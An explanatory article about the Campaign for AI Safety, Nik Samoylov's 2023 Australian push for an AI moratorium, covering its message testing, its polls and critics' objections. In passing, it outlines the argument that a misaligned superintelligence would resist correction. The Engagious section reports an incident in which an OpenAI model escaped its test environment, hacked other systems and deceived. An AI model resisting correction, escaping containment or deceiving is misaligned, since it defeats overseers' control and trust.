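# Campaign for AI Safety: Nik Samoylov's Polling and Advocacy for an AI Moratorium

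## How the campaign was founded, what it asked for and how it ended

The Campaign for AI Safety was a small Australian association that spent about seven months of 2023 trying to win public support for a moratorium on advanced artificial intelligence. Nik Samoylov, who runs a market research company, founded and coordinated it. He and a handful of helpers tested wordings on the public, commissioned opinion polls, petitioned the Australian parliament, answered government consultations and bought advertisements. Most public information about the campaign comes from its own newsletters, which its members reposted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources.

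The campaigners feared that AI could kill everyone. People in the field call this an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The argument is roughly that developers cannot simply write in the aims they want, because they train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Getting a system to pursue the intended aims is the problem of alignment, which nobody has solved. Meanwhile, companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. According to the argument, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would resist correction because correction would get in the way of those aims. It would be better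 at resisting than people would be at correcting it, so they might not get a second attempt.

There has been dispute throughout over how many experts believe this and how strongly. In late May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other leading figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories kept it to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These figures are personal judgements, and no one has a method for measuring the actual risk.

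A moratorium, or pause, is a legally enforced halt to developing more capable AI. Its supporters would stop capabilities research, which makes systems able to do more, but let safety research continue. Proposals usually focus on hardware because governments can find chips and buildings more easily than ideas. Companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on very large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres.

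### March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wrote that governments "should institute a moratorium" if the labs did not act quickly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher hostile to the movement, writes in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that many signatories did not believe in extinction from AI and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

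Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger, thought the letter asked for far too little. A week later he published an essay in *TIME* titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wanted governments to close every large cluster of GPUs (the chips used for training), end all large training runs, track each GPU sold, and be prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. On 30 March a reporter brought up his argument at a White House press briefing, and people laughed.

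### The founding post and its critics

Samoylov thought the laughter showed how far public debate was from a sensible position. He made his case in a post called *Campaign for AI Safety: Please join me* (2023) on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have been discussed longest. The post dates from about 1 April, since it refers to the briefing as recent and the campaign was announcing a competition before the end of that month. He wrote that he generally agreed with Yudkowsky, and that the world should radically slow capability advances, put enormous resources into alignment research, and pass laws and treaties to hold things together until someone worked out a solution. He thought public understanding was missing. "Few people laugh at nuclear weapons now," he wrote, and he believed a campaign could change attitudes to AI in the same way.

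Samoylov said the staff was "just me and my wife" and that he did not know exactly how the campaign would run or which countries it should focus on. His background was in consulting and market research, so he offered to coordinate. He asked for people who knew advertising, law, politics, accounting or how to build a website.

The replies were friendly but mostly worried. One commenter warned that someone who has just concluded that AI is a very big deal can feel compelled to act at once, and told Samoylov to find the people already working on the problem before succumbing to the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that a harmful plan is more likely to go ahead when more people are able to act on it alone. If ten people each independently have a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, and any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 65%. Whoever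 acts will tend to be someone who misjudged the plan and cannot tell that they did.

Samoylov confirmed the premise, saying he had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense" until a rude shock a couple of weeks earlier. He promised to take the advice about consulting others. But he firmly believed that nobody would solve alignment soon, that the best course was to shut down progress on capabilities indefinitely, and that this would not happen "without the force of law".

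If Samoylov was right about the law, knowing how to persuade voters mattered at least as much as knowing how neural networks work, and a market researcher had as good a claim to try as anyone. But the warning still applied. A clumsy campaign could set back legislation as easily as research, and the first commenter had worried about just this kind of conviction, which Samoylov had held for only two weeks.

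One reader argued for consulting others first by claiming that Elon Musk's determination to act before talking to anyone had led to the creation of OpenAI. Another user corrected this, saying that Musk had discussed the plan over dinner with a group that included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, whom safety researchers respect. The first reader accepted the correction and regretted only that nobody with Yudkowsky's outlook had been there. The correction somewhat weakens the case for consulting first, because it shows that people can consult widely and still do what critics later deplore.

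Other objections concerned what a campaign would say. One was that if it asked governments to fund alignment research, the money might go to people who merely relabelled their work. Another commenter disputed the claim on Samoylov's site that small groups of AI researchers must not make the critical decisions, replying that politicians might well be worse because they would probably be clueless and concerned with appearances. A third had no enthusiasm for seeking attention or advertising "without a communicative goal" and feared that ordinary political messaging would engage the less intelligent parts of people's judgement, but asked Samoylov to treat this as the slight hesitation of "some rando in the field". Somebody else found it odd that the website carried no names. One reader was supportive and wanted an organisation devoted solely to a global moratorium.

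Neither Samoylov nor his critics had evidence for their views on whether a public campaign would do good or harm. He did answer the question of a communicative goal within weeks, when he made surveys of competing wordings his main work.

### Whether mass outreach was still an open question

The argument resumed when a supporter copied one of the first newsletters to LessWrong and the EA Forum. The supporter added that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over". The outreach was happening, the supporter wrote, and readers only had to decide how to take part.

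A commenter on LessWrong called this a fallacy, arguing that people who have started something can stop. Even if they couldn't, the commenter said, whether it was a good idea would still matter to those deciding whether to put in more money and effort, and to anyone who wanted to learn from the mistake. Another reader, on the EA Forum, found the statement hostile and saw a decent chance that well-meaning people would do significant harm to future efforts, since policy and advocacy are complicated in any field. But this reader had also spoken to Samoylov and thought some of his work was great, especially his testing of wordings.

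A second supporter then defended the remark, writing that analysis paralysis could be lethal. The supporter asked what "future efforts" the critic had in mind, given that there were perhaps "a few months" to get a pause in place for a 90% chance of survival.

The real disagreement was more about timing than outreach. A botched campaign could spoil a later, better one, which is a serious risk if the politics will run for years but matters little if the decision will come within months. The few months passed without a pause. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which is much less than a moratorium. The supporter's claim was about humanity's odds, so it isn't refuted by people still being alive. But the politics did run for years, which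 supports the cautious side's argument about timing.

### What it asked for

The campaign set out its demands most fully in the brief for a treaty-drafting contest, *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), dated 28 April in LessWrong's copy. Entrants were to draw on Yudkowsky's essay. Their treaty had to shut down large clusters of AI chips, prohibit the use of quantum computers in any AI work, set up an international body with enforcement powers, and require countries to criminalize developing any form of AGI or superintelligence. It also had to ban training any model with more than 500 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

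A reader of the EA Forum copy noted that this last limit was below the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019 and whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. A ban at that level would have covered many translation and speech-recognition models as well as frontier AI. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay didn't mention quantum computers, and was told that the list was inspired by the essay, not taken from it. The treaty was to stay in force until there was universal agreement that it was safe and ethical to resume, so, read literally, it would have let one unconvinced government keep the ban in place indefinitely.

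In June the campaign paid for an advertisement, Above the Law's *Advancing AI Safety* (2023). It said that advances in AI capabilities endangered everyone alive and "must be indefinitely stopped" by prohibiting general capabilities research and by monitoring certain computer chips and making fewer of them.

By August the campaign was using milder language in public. In the press release for a poll it had commissioned, Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023), it described its aims as increasing public understanding of the dangers and encouraging regulation to prevent biosecurity risks, the use of autonomous weapons, "uncontrollable and overly capable AI" and human extinction. The word "moratorium" does not appear, although Samoylov, in his comment on the poll, urged the government not to delay "banning the development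 of dangerous AI". Samoylov and a few volunteers also wrote a policy document listing the campaign's demands, with the moderate title "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity".

The change seems to reflect a difference in audience. In September 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety told its own subscribers that it welcomed a Californian safety bill and a plan by two US senators to license AI training, but complained that no current proposal would prevent or even delay superintelligence.

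### People and money

The campaign was an unincorporated association, according to both the competition brief and the advertisement. In Australia, this is a group of people with a common purpose but no legal existence apart from its members, so the individuals who sign its contracts are generally personally liable for them.

Few names recur in the newsletters. Around the start of June, in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, Samoylov thanked Nayanika Kundu for the first promotion of the competition, Dee Kathuria for the wording and design of billboards, and Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong for their work on a response to Britain's competition regulator. In a later newsletter, the campaign thanked Wong for her work on a submission to a committee of the South Australian parliament. By the end of June, Jolyn Khoo shared the byline with Samoylov, and their *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*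 (Khoo and Samoylov, 2023) reported on the campaign's petition and on protests by PauseAI, a separate movement that calls for a pause on frontier AI. The campaign also advertised a Slack workspace, AGI Moratorium HQ, which had more than 160 members in its early days, but they were like-minded people busy with their own projects.

The Campaign for AI Safety was always short of money. In the newsletter that set off the dispute over outreach, it said it had $2,073.24 in its account, without specifying the currency, and that it cost more than that per week to run. In early August it told subscribers that it had ended the financial year, on 30 June 2023, with AUD 37.33 in the bank. Only paying members could see the full financial reports, so the public never saw how much money came in or who gave it.

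The campaign clearly handled more money than its closing balance shows. It had promised AUD 5,500 in competition prizes, nearly 150 times that balance, and it commissioned the Roy Morgan poll within weeks. Somebody was covering the difference, but the newsletters do not name the person. Even so, the campaign was asking its readers to take out subscriptions, and its finances fit poorly with Weiss-Blatt's description in Techdirt of a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" with half a billion dollars from effective altruist funders.

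### The end

The Campaign for AI Safety's last known newsletter dates from late October 2023, between the PauseAI protests of the 21st and the international AI safety summit that opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November. Nothing in it suggests that the campaign was about to end. The campaign was running a few billboards in London ahead of the summit and wanted donations to pay for advertising there. It was also revising its main policy document and asked readers to tell it about any government inquiries it had missed.

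The campaign also replied to Weiss-Blatt, who had just published two articles accusing such groups of testing messages to push a fringe fear into the mainstream. It said she had picked screenshots from its website to fit "a contrived narrative", and thanked her for the publicity.

The available record ends there. Neither Samoylov nor anyone else involved appears to have announced that the campaign was closing or published a reason. An unincorporated association can lapse without any entry in a company register, so the date the campaign ceased to exist, if there was one, is uncertain. It is also unclear what Samoylov did next. There is no sign that the campaign merged with another group or handed over its work. The most likely partner would have been the Existential Risk Observatory, which also surveyed the public about extinction from AI, but Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting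 to influence public policy*, a summary of Weiss-Blatt's articles, lists the two as separate organisations, and there is no later announcement of a merger.

PauseAI Australia, a non-profit with no known connection to Samoylov's campaign, has since taken up the cause. One of its founding directors, a maths teacher, describes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* how he began approaching politicians in early 2025. According to PauseAI, the group had emailed every Liberal MP and senator about existential risk by April 2026.

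## How the campaign tested its wording

In spring 2023, Samoylov told subscribers that his focus for the month was message testing, which means surveying people's reactions to different wordings to find the one that works best. He wanted to turn the results into a handbook on communicating existential risk from AI and calling for a moratorium.

### From supporters' drafts to billboards

Some of the wording came from supporters, whom Samoylov asked to write narratives (cases for a moratorium) and add them to a collection. He would then show these to survey respondents to see which did best. He had already tested billboards in a survey and invited subscribers to look at the results. The campaign would use the scores to guide what it printed and, through the handbook, what other campaigners said.

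After a trial radio advertisement aired, Samoylov concluded that the script had to mention AI in several places because some people would tune in halfway through.

This procedure can only rank the wordings that go into it. Supporters will mostly write down the arguments that convinced them, and people who joined a campaign for an AI moratorium in its first weeks were not typical of the public. Samoylov was also looking for narratives "that can convince people of the need of such moratorium", so the answers could only be used to judge the wordings. This is normal in advertising research, but it means the results are not evidence of whether a moratorium is a good idea.

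Luck also matters when a researcher tests many wordings and keeps the winner. Suppose half of the public would agree with each of twenty phrases. If the researcher tries each phrase on a different group of 100 people, the top phrase will score about 59% on average by chance, and should fall back to about 50% in a second test. The remedy is to use larger samples or test again, and Samoylov retested at least one phrase.

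### "Godlike AI"

That phrase was "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the headline of a Financial Times essay in April 2023. The campaign had found that people, especially older people, responded poorly to it. In a newsletter around the start of June, Samoylov reported a second round of research, which compared the phrase with others of similar meaning on two measures, agreeableness and concern. He did not define either, but the first was presumably how readily people accepted a statement containing the phrase, and the second how much it worried them. The newsletter gave only the direction of each difference, without the sample size, question wording or scores.

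None of the alternatives beat "godlike AI" on both agreeableness and concern. Respondents found "superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" more agreeable but less concerning. They found "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" more concerning but less agreeable. The spelling "godlike" did better than "God-like". Samoylov concluded that "godlike AI" was a decent working term alongside others, especially for younger audiences.

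This supports the phrase less than it seems to, because although no alternative beat "godlike AI" on both agreement and concern, "godlike AI" did not beat any of those four on both either. A campaigner choosing between them has to weigh agreement against concern, and that depends on what the campaign needs. A parliament will pass a law more easily if most voters mildly agree with it, which favours the comparison with two-year-olds. A protest needs a few people alarmed enough to turn up, and "killer AI" might attract them even if it puts most others off. Samoylov wanted a law and also needed donors, so a phrase between these two was a reasonable choice.

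Neither score measures how accurate a term is. "Killer AI" suggests weapons designed to kill, but the campaign mainly feared systems that would kill people while pursuing another aim. "Species" suggests something that lives and breeds. "Uncontrollable AI" probably comes closest to what the campaign believed, but it was less agreeable than "godlike AI", perhaps because most people assume that somebody can always switch a computer off.

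A high score also doesn't show that a phrase will get anyone to act, because Samoylov's two scores covered only what respondents thought of it. To learn that, a campaigner has to publish competing versions and watch what people do. Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters did this for climate protest, working with Extinction Rebellion UK. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes their randomised trial of Facebook advertisements, which reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The trial compared an urgent, directive message with a polite invitation to see which better encouraged people to engage with local climate events.

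### The charge of manipulation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's two October 2023 articles were largely about message testing. According to Ben's Bites' summary of them, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people to learn which narratives best convinced them that AI would cause human extinction, then tailored their messages by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In Weiss-Blatt's view, the groups wanted to create a sense of imminent threat so that politicians would accept severe restrictions, including surveillance and the criminalisation of AI research.

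When the Campaign for AI Safety accused her of cherry-picking screenshots, it did not say which ones were misleading or what she had left out. The reply was poor because the campaign did test how convincing narratives were, and Samoylov had recommended "godlike AI" for younger audiences in particular. But the campaign hadn't hidden this. The screenshots came from its own website, and Samoylov had invited subscribers to send requests if they wanted to know more about public opinion.

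A campaigner can fit words to an audience without manipulating it, for example by changing a radio script so that late listeners know what it is about. It becomes manipulative when the campaigner picks a phrase because it frightens people, knowing that it will give them a false idea of the danger. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" both worried respondents more than "godlike AI" did, but of the two, only "uncontrollable AI" fairly describes what Samoylov feared. A campaigner who wanted to be honest would therefore have had a reason to choose it apart from its score.

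It also matters whether the campaign made the same claim to different audiences. A Republican who heard about "dangerous AI" and a Democrat who heard about "superintelligent AI" would have heard more or less the same claim, since the campaign thought superintelligent AI was dangerous. Its demands were less consistent. They sounded milder in its press release than in its newsletters, so a reader of the press release could have supported the campaign without realising how much it wanted to ban.

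Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, later made a similar criticism of AI's opponents in general, crediting Weiss-Blatt's newsletter for one of his examples. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. Samoylov does fairly well by this standard, because he was already convinced of the danger when he began testing wording. He also mostly kept to that danger, although the press release mentioned autonomous weapons and biosecurity too.

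Tailoring wording by party may also have a practical drawback. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, measuring signatures on online petitions among other outcomes. They found that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". Choosing a different adjective for Republicans falls far short of making AI a party issue, but a campaign known for using a different script for each party might help make it one.

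### What later tests found

Samoylov's "godlike AI" test compared different wordings on one subject, whereas *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) later compared messages on several subjects and found that those about extinction did badly. Researchers from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person.

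The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Unlike a rating scale, it does not let respondents rate everything as important. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

Some theme has to come last, so the result does not show that the extinction messages left people unmoved. The test also used only three messages per theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and other wordings on extinction might have done better than the three tested. The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception fits Samoylov's finding that "godlike AI" suited younger audiences,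 although neither result is strong evidence by itself.

A message about extinction could also worry most of its readers and still rank below one about jobs. To find out whether it worries them, researchers have to question the same people twice. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, participants rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a media item. This design has its own weaknesses. People who have just seen a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and they give the warning more attention than drivers give a billboard.

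Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to measure actions as well as opinions. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes an experiment that would tell each group of respondents about a different harm from AI, then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a step such as signing a petition. The proposal warns that messages that work in a survey may fail outside it. Ng reports that in a large study by a British group, the extinction argument largely failed, while arguments about AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm did better.

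Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction does badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers remote from their own experience. The researchers concede that they inferred these reasons from work in other fields. Nuclear war is a counterexample, and Samoylov had cited it in his founding post as proof that people can learn to take a threat seriously. The 1983 television film *The Day After* shifted opinion on nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. Samoylov had nothing similar to show people in 2023, and a different choice of adjective could not have made up for that.

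Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. In July 2026, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced this argument with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

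Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it published no figures. The incident may therefore not account for the whole effect. The script that worked also left catastrophe and regulation until the end. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the incident.

In the first round, participants supported six policies, including federal testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This seems to weaken Samoylov's view that the public first had to understand the danger, although none of the policies was a moratorium. People may accept incident reports without much persuasion and still want a far stronger reason to accept an indefinite ban.

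Leading with jobs and children is also easier to criticize as manipulative than anything in the "godlike AI" test. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend it as a way to build support for rules that would also guard against catastrophe, and they consider stories of present-day harm useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about chatbots and children because those topics poll better is doing roughly what Ng objects to, unless the campaigner cares about both and is open about it. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that the strategy might produce only shallow measures, such as age restrictions on chatbots, rather than rules that guard against catastrophe.

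It is unclear whether Samoylov finished his handbook. If he did, it did not become the standard reference. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a later post on the EA Forum, describes the people trying to explain AI to the public as "largely guessing", with no shared, trusted place to find the evidence.

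## What its opinion polls asked and found

Unlike a message test, an opinion poll estimates how many people hold a view, so it needs a representative sample and neutral questions. The Campaign for AI Safety ran or paid for at least three such polls in 2023, in Australia, the United States and Taiwan, but outsiders can check the figures only for the Australian one.

### The Roy Morgan poll

Samoylov has his own research company, Conjointly, according to Startup Daily (2023), but the campaign used the polling firm Roy Morgan for its Australian poll. From 9 to 11 August 2023, Roy Morgan surveyed 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over by text message. It asked half of them whether they agreed that "Overall, artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves", and the other half whether they agreed with the reverse, that AI solves more problems than it creates. It then asked everyone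 to explain their answer in their own words and to say whether they believed AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades".

Across the two halves combined, 57% thought AI creates more problems than it solves, and 43% thought the opposite. On extinction, 20% said yes and 80% said no. Neither result includes undecided respondents, so Roy Morgan either offered no "unsure" option or left those answers out of the percentages.

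Pollsters use a split ballot, which sends opposite statements to random halves of a sample, because some people agree with almost any statement. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, but one person in ten agrees with whatever statement they get. A poll using only the hostile statement would report 55% against AI, and one using only the friendly statement would report 45%. Averaging the two gives the correct 50%. Roy Morgan published only the combined figure, so it isn't clear how far apart its halves were, but the design answers the objection that this habit of agreeing inflated the 57%. The extinction question had no reverse version, so the same habit could have raised the 20% a little.

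Roy Morgan weighted the percentages, counting some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population. Before weighting, 903 of the 1,481 respondents (61%) took the critical side. The raw sample probably had too many older people or too many women, since both groups were more critical of AI.

The margin of error is how far a poll's percentage might be off because of chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage as a fraction and n is the number of people sampled. This gives about 2.5 points either way for the 57% and 2.0 for the 20%. Weighting widens both margins. If it had the same effect as losing a third of the sample, the margin for the 57% would be about 3.1 points, which still leaves a clear majority. The formula doesn't account for any differences between people who answer a pollster's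 text messages and people who ignore them, and Roy Morgan's release gives no response rate.

### Who was worried

Women were more critical of AI than men, by 62% to 52%. With about 740 people of each sex, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 5 points, so this difference is probably real. Among people under 35, 51% thought AI creates more problems than it solves, compared with 65% of those aged 50 to 64.

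People in regional Australia were more critical than those in the capital cities, by 61% to 56%. A gap that small could be due to chance, but Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a repeat of the poll with 3,543 adults, in which the regions were again more critical, by 69% to 63%. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the same pattern in two polls.

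In 2023, 37% of Tasmanians polled said AI presents a risk of extinction, the highest figure Roy Morgan reported for any group, and several news stories repeated it. But Tasmania has about 2% of Australia's people, so a proportional sample would have included only about 32 Tasmanians, and 37% of them is 12 people. The margin of error for a group that size is about 17 points, so chance could easily explain the drop to 15% in the 2025 poll, the lowest figure of any state.

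Among people who thought AI creates more problems than it solves, 28% saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10% of those who thought it solves more. These figures fit the national figure of 20%, since 28% of the first group's 57% is 16% of all Australians, and 10% of the second group's 43% is just over 4%. The other 72% of the first group, or about 41% of all Australians, were critical of AI but did not see a risk of extinction, which was the danger that led Samoylov to start the campaign.

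### Did people want regulation?

Samoylov said the poll "suggests that people want government regulation", and Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, saw "a clear need for regulation in the AI space". The only evidence for either comment was what people wrote when they explained their view of AI, since Roy Morgan had not asked about regulation or a moratorium.

Campbell's article for the trade site HR Leader, *20% of Aussies believe AI could lead to our extinction*, gives the percentages for those explanations. Critics most often mentioned job losses (15%), followed by the need for regulation (13%), misuse (11%), unknown consequences (10%) and new problems AI will create (8%). Campbell mislabels these as reasons "for why AI needs regulation", which would make the regulation answer circular. Among people who thought AI solves more problems, 9% wrote that regulation can reduce the problems.

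Weighting the two camps by size, about 11% of all respondents brought up regulation. That is far from a majority, but people can want regulation without thinking to mention it in a text message. The pollster Talbot Mills found such a gap when it surveyed 2,010 Australian adults in January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Asked to name the biggest risk of AI, 1% named weak regulation. When the same people chose between approaches to regulating AI, 36% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 53% wanted a "balanced approach" with clear rules that still allow innovation. The balanced option was easy to like, but few people chose minimal rules.

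Samoylov was therefore probably right that Australians wanted regulation, although his own poll was weak evidence for it. The poll provided no evidence for the ban on dangerous AI that he later urged.

Fewer critics volunteered extinction as a reason than volunteered "new problems", the fifth most common reason, though more than a quarter said yes when asked about it. Some may have had extinction in mind when they wrote about unknown consequences. Most of those who said yes seem to accept that the risk exists without counting it as their main complaint.

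### "Presents a risk" and "will end humanity"

The extinction figure changed meaning as people repeated it. In the campaign's newsletter, Khoo and Samoylov wrote that every fifth Australian "anticipates the risk" of extinction. Levine called it "a real risk" and said that people were "so concerned", although the question did not mention concern. B&T, an advertising trade magazine, wrote in its headline that 20% "Think It'll Lead To Human Extinction!" Startup Daily wrote in its summary line that 20% believe AI "will end humanity in the next 20 years".

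The poll had no question about how large the risk was, so it does not show how many of the 20% thought extinction was likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can say that AI presents a risk and still expect humanity to survive.

In the same summer, Jamie Elsey and David Moss surveyed about 2,400 American adults for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asking for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) estimated that only 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. If Australians thought similarly and took "presents a risk" to mean any chance at all, far more than 20% should have said yes, even allowing for the shorter period. Respondents must have taken the phrase to mean a higher chance than that, with each person choosing their own threshold.

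B&T's article mentioned the 80% who said no, but left them out of its headline. Other outlets made plainer mistakes. Information Age's *Majority believe AI will create more problems than it solves* reversed the youngest group's answer, reporting that 51% of people under 35 "think AI is as good as the hype" when 51% had taken the critical side. FST Media's *How do Australians see the role of AI* rounded 57% up to "nearly two out of three". After the 2025 poll, Future Campus' headline, *1 IN 4 Australians believe humanity could be extinct by 2045*, was fair because it used the word "could".

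The campaign did not cause any of these errors, and its own paraphrase was milder than the headlines. The coverage brought the small association national attention, with a mention on Sky News and articles in at least five other outlets by the campaign's count.

### The American tracker and the Taiwan survey

The campaign also ran a repeated US survey, which it called an "x-risk perception tracker", to measure changes in opinion. In September 2023, Khoo and Samoylov reported on the second wave, conducted on 27 and 28 August. They wrote that perception of existential risk had "remained steady", while more Americans "seem to agree" that AGI would come soon and that advanced AI would be incorrigible, meaning it would resist correction.

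The newsletter's text has no percentages, sample size or question wording, and no fuller report appears to be public. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the changes are real, and small changes between polls are often noise. If each wave had 1,000 respondents and about half agreed with a statement, the figure would have to move by more than 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The belief described as "steady" could therefore have risen or fallen modestly, and the apparent growth in the other two could be due to chance. The word "seem" suggests that Khoo and Samoylov knew the changes were uncertain.

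Rethink Priorities made a similar comparison and published enough to make it usable. In June, Elsey and Moss repeated an April question about how much people worried about AI in daily life. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. They calculated that a random American from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random American from April, where 50% would mean no change. They judged any difference to be small, and possibly zero.

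Even less is known about the polling in Taiwan. In October 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety told subscribers that it had carried out an "AI perception check" there. Paying supporters could see the results, but the free newsletter gave no figures. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its voters' views would matter to any moratorium that works by controlling hardware, but the campaign didn't say whether it chose Taiwan for that reason.

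There is no sign that the campaign hid unwelcome findings, but outsiders cannot rule this out, because they can see one survey in full, one only as a single sentence and one not at all. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) warns that, for some organisations, whether they release a survey "may depend on its results".

### How wording moves the answer

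Two American polls from early 2023 suggest how much a question's wording can affect the result. In January, Monmouth University asked by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 9% expected more good. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question online and estimated that 48% expected more good. Opinion can't have changed that much in under three months. Rethink Priorities pointed out that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind, but could not say for certain what caused the gap.

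Estimates of the risk of extinction vary just as much between polls. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% in the next fifty. A YouGov poll that spring set no time limit, and 44% called it somewhat or very likely. The answer format also matters. Public First asked respondents to choose from six probabilities of extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Elsey and Moss let people give any percentage for the period to 2100, and the median was 15%.

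Many of these respondents had probably never considered the matter. Rethink Priorities worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot when asked. Such answers depend heavily on what the question suggests.

This is why the Roy Morgan figure can't be used as the start of a trend that continues through other organisations' polls. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asks Australians whether the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits, or the reverse. In 2024, 52% chose the risks, and in 2026 64% did. The Safe AI Campaign asked nearly the same question but let people say they were unsure, and 46% chose the risks in both August 2025 and January 2026. In date order, all the Australian results are 57%, 52%, 46%, 65%, 46% and 64%, which wrongly suggests that public opinion shifted every few months.

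Much of that movement comes from the "unsure" option, which 21% chose in January 2026. Excluding those people raises the Safe AI Campaign's figure from 46% to 58%, much closer to the Lowy Institute's 64%. The remaining difference could come from the samples, the wording or the dates.

It is more sensible to compare each series only with itself. The Lowy Institute's figure rose by 12 points in two years. Between 2023 and 2025, Roy Morgan's rose from 57% to 65%, and its extinction figure rose from 20% to 25%. Both of Roy Morgan's increases are at least about twice what chance would readily explain. The 2025 poll left out 16- and 17-year-olds, but they are too few to account for the 8-point rise. The rise on extinction is slightly less certain, because in 2025 people first answered extra questions about the problems AI caused them personally, which could have made them gloomier.

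### Questions about a pause

The campaign wanted a moratorium, but none of its published polls asked Australians about one. Pollsters elsewhere did ask, and the wording again made a large difference. AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll from early April 2023 in which 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading a message in favour of it. A second YouGov poll that month found 58% support. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and estimated support at 51%. In July, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution.

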